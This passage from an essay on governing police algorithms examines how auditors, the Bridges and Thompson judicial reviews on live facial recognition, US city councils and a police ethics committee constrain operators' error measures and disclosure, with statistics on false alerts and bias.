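Auditors have done more than most to replace operators' measures with their own. New York's comptroller counted confirmed shootings, and Britain's National Audit Office counted the families whose child benefit HMRC had wrongly stopped. But both could only recommend changes, and New York's police renewed their contract against the comptroller's advice.

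Auditors also depend on someone deciding that an audit is needed. According to Parallel Parliament, British ministers asked the police inspectorate to check the safeguards on face searches only after they learned of bias in the software. A person the software had wrongly matched could not have ordered that inspection.

### What *Bridges* required

Two judicial reviews have tested live facial recognition in the courts of England and Wales. In a judicial review, judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is good. In one, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over a trial in which the force scanned an estimated 500,000 faces. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), Bridges won on three of five grounds. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and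 who to put on the watchlist, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that it had not done enough to check the software for bias.

The finding on bias is based on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The police had cited an officer's analysis of 290 alerts as evidence that the software was unbiased.

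| | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 208 | 72% |

The officer saw no bias in these figures. The gap between men and women could have arisen because two faces on the watchlist resembled many passers-by, or because fewer wanted women walked past. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) rejected the analysis because it covered only people who had triggered an alert. To check for bias, the police also needed to know the race and sex of everyone scanned. They could not know this because, to protect privacy, the system deleted the data of people it did not flag. The judges accepted that, but said the software might still be biased and the force had to test it.

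The judges also rejected several excuses. A trial is not exempt, since that is when a force most needs the information. Having an officer check each alert is not enough, because people also misidentify faces. The vendor had refused to release details of its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges called understandable, but the police could not pass their duty to the vendor. A public body that lacks the information must get it, often by consulting the groups affected. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the judgment as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm for discrimination.

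The duty governs how a public body makes its decisions. Once a force has rigorously considered the evidence of bias, it can choose how much weight to give that evidence. If someone used the duty to challenge the police chiefs' decision to restore the lower threshold for database searches, a court would ask whether the chiefs had properly considered the bias, not whether they had chosen the right threshold. Separate laws against discrimination might prohibit the result, but Bridges did not bring a claim under them.

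### What *Thompson* decided

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second case. Thompson is the community worker whom the Met's cameras wrongly matched in 2024 with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted that he was the wanted man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met later settled his original claim and agreed to pay him. The remaining claim challenged the policy the Met had adopted in September 2024.

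Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the challenge in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* in April. The claimants argued that the policy breached their rights to privacy, free expression and assembly because it gave officers too much freedom over where to put the cameras. The judges found that the rules on purpose, place and watchlist, together with senior officers' duty to weigh people's rights, were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. *Bridges* had criticised the lack of such rules.

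The judges asked for a summary of the evidence on accuracy and recorded errors relative to both faces and alerts, the two denominators that police and campaigners argue over. From January to September 10, 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were wrong. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which took part in the case, compared the number of people found with the size of the watchlist. In a typical deployment, the cameras found around nine people against a watchlist of 15,537, equal to about 0.06%.

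Neither court ruled on what error rate is acceptable. In *Bridges*, the judges saw that 72% of alerts had been wrong but considered that figure only as evidence about bias. They also held that the use of the cameras was proportionate, weighing the potential benefits against the minor impact on Bridges, who was not on the watchlist. In *Thompson*, nobody challenged the accuracy figures, and the claimants neither brought a claim under the equality duty nor argued that the policy was disproportionate. The judges added that it was not for the court to decide whether the watchlists were an effective style of policing.

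They also refused to admit reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, on how much of London the policy would let police cover. They said judicial review rarely needs expert evidence, because it does not decide whether a policy is wise. Someone who wants a court to examine the statistics therefore needs a legal claim that depends on them, as Bridges had. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) concludes that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered.

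The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) says the court was not concerned with live facial recognition's merits as a policing tool. After the Met won the case, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, went further and said the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design", according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

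The lawsuit may still have improved the policy. Two weeks after Thompson and Carlo sued, the Met asked them to pause the case while it carried out a review, and accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear. But the Met had decided on a review two months before they sued, so any improvement was not due to the lawsuit alone.

### City councils and ethics committees

More than 20 American cities and counties have passed ordinances that give elected councils control over police surveillance. Typically, the police must publish a policy and an impact report, hold a public hearing and win a council vote before they buy or use a technology. Some cities also have advisory boards of residents.

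These arrangements have changed some decisions. Oakland's council, which has an advisory privacy commission, banned city use of facial recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in 2021. In San Diego, the privacy board opposed a plan in 2023 for streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, but the council approved it. A council's control also depends on the police telling it what they are doing. New Orleans allowed its police to use facial recognition only for particular searches, but in 2025 reporters revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network.

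West Midlands Police, in central England, has had an ethics committee since 2019. Its independent members advise the chief constable and the elected commissioner on data projects, and the committee publishes its papers. In 2020 the committee considered a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had reported a hit rate as high as 75%, but after they found a coding error, the rate dropped below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support the work in its existing form, and police never used the model on the public.

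The developers found the error themselves, so they might have stopped without the committee. But the committee made them explain the new figures to outsiders and put the problem on the public record. It can only advise, and its members do not represent the people a model would flag. Marion Oswald, who has chaired the committee, is the lead author of the proposal for a stricter national regulator.

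### Operators as agents of the public

The law article *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* makes a general argument for outside control. It treats public bodies, and to some extent companies, as agents acting on behalf of a principal, the public. These agents know more about their systems than the public does and have interests of their own, such as saving money or avoiding criticism. If they also decide what to disclose, the public cannot tell whether they are acting in its interest.

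The article proposes using error rates as a warning sign. If a system makes many more mistakes of one kind than the other, or many more for one group, the operator should have to explain why or disclose more, though the pattern would not prove wrongdoing. Philadelphia's probation department, for example, could have explained its errors by pointing to the ten-to-one ratio it had chosen in advance.

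The record supports much of this argument. British police chiefs knew their database software was biased when they lowered the threshold, and the data protection regulator learned of the bias more than a year later. But some operators disclose more than they have to. The Met publishes its alerts, and Amsterdam let journalists test a model that had embarrassed the city.

A harder problem for the theory is that the public is not a single principal. An operator can serve victims faithfully while failing the people it wrongly flags. Disclosure would show which group the operator had favoured, but someone would still have to decide whether it was right to do so.

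### Expertise, secrecy and elections

Operators say they need discretion because they understand the work. In *Thompson*, the judges agreed that the public would expect police to use their experience when choosing where to put cameras. The Met's choice of threshold also supports this view. After it settled on 0.64, none of its next 453 alerts under the new policy were false. At the earlier false-alert rate of 2.1%, about nine or ten would have been expected. The improvement was too large to be luck, though the new policy and different locations may have contributed.

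Experts are better at predicting the results of a threshold than at deciding which results are acceptable. An engineer can estimate how many more suspects and wrong results a lower threshold would produce, but whether lowering it is worthwhile depends on how one weighs the harms. The police chiefs who restored the lower threshold for database searches had plenty of expertise, but they judged the change by the number of leads.

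The case for secrecy is that people could evade a system if they knew how it worked. This is plausible for welfare fraud, where claimants who knew which answers raised their risk score could change them. It is a weaker reason to keep the threshold for database face searches secret, because suspects cannot change their faces to score below it. Publishing error rates by group would help fraudsters and suspects even less.

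Vendors also want to protect their trade secrets, and a buyer can demand an independent test without exposing them. Tests like the National Physical Laboratory's do not require a vendor to publish its code or training data.

Police also point to democratic accountability. In PoliticsHome, Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, cites oversight by elected commissioners and mayors, the work of local ethics panels, and polls showing majority support. Rowley puts support among Londoners at about 80% and has urged Parliament not to over-regulate. The accountability argument is serious because a regulator or judge who overruled a popular policy would need a good reason.

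Elections are an imprecise way to choose a measure, however. Chicago's voters could support the return of gunshot detection, but their vote did not settle what should count as a correct alert. Voters also need to know about problems before they vote. England and Wales last elected police commissioners in May 2024, and the public did not learn about the biased database searches until December 2025. The government plans to abolish the commissioners in 2028.

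The people a system wrongly flags are usually too few to decide an election. They can still get help from elected politicians, as families did when MPs criticised HMRC for how it had stopped their child benefit.
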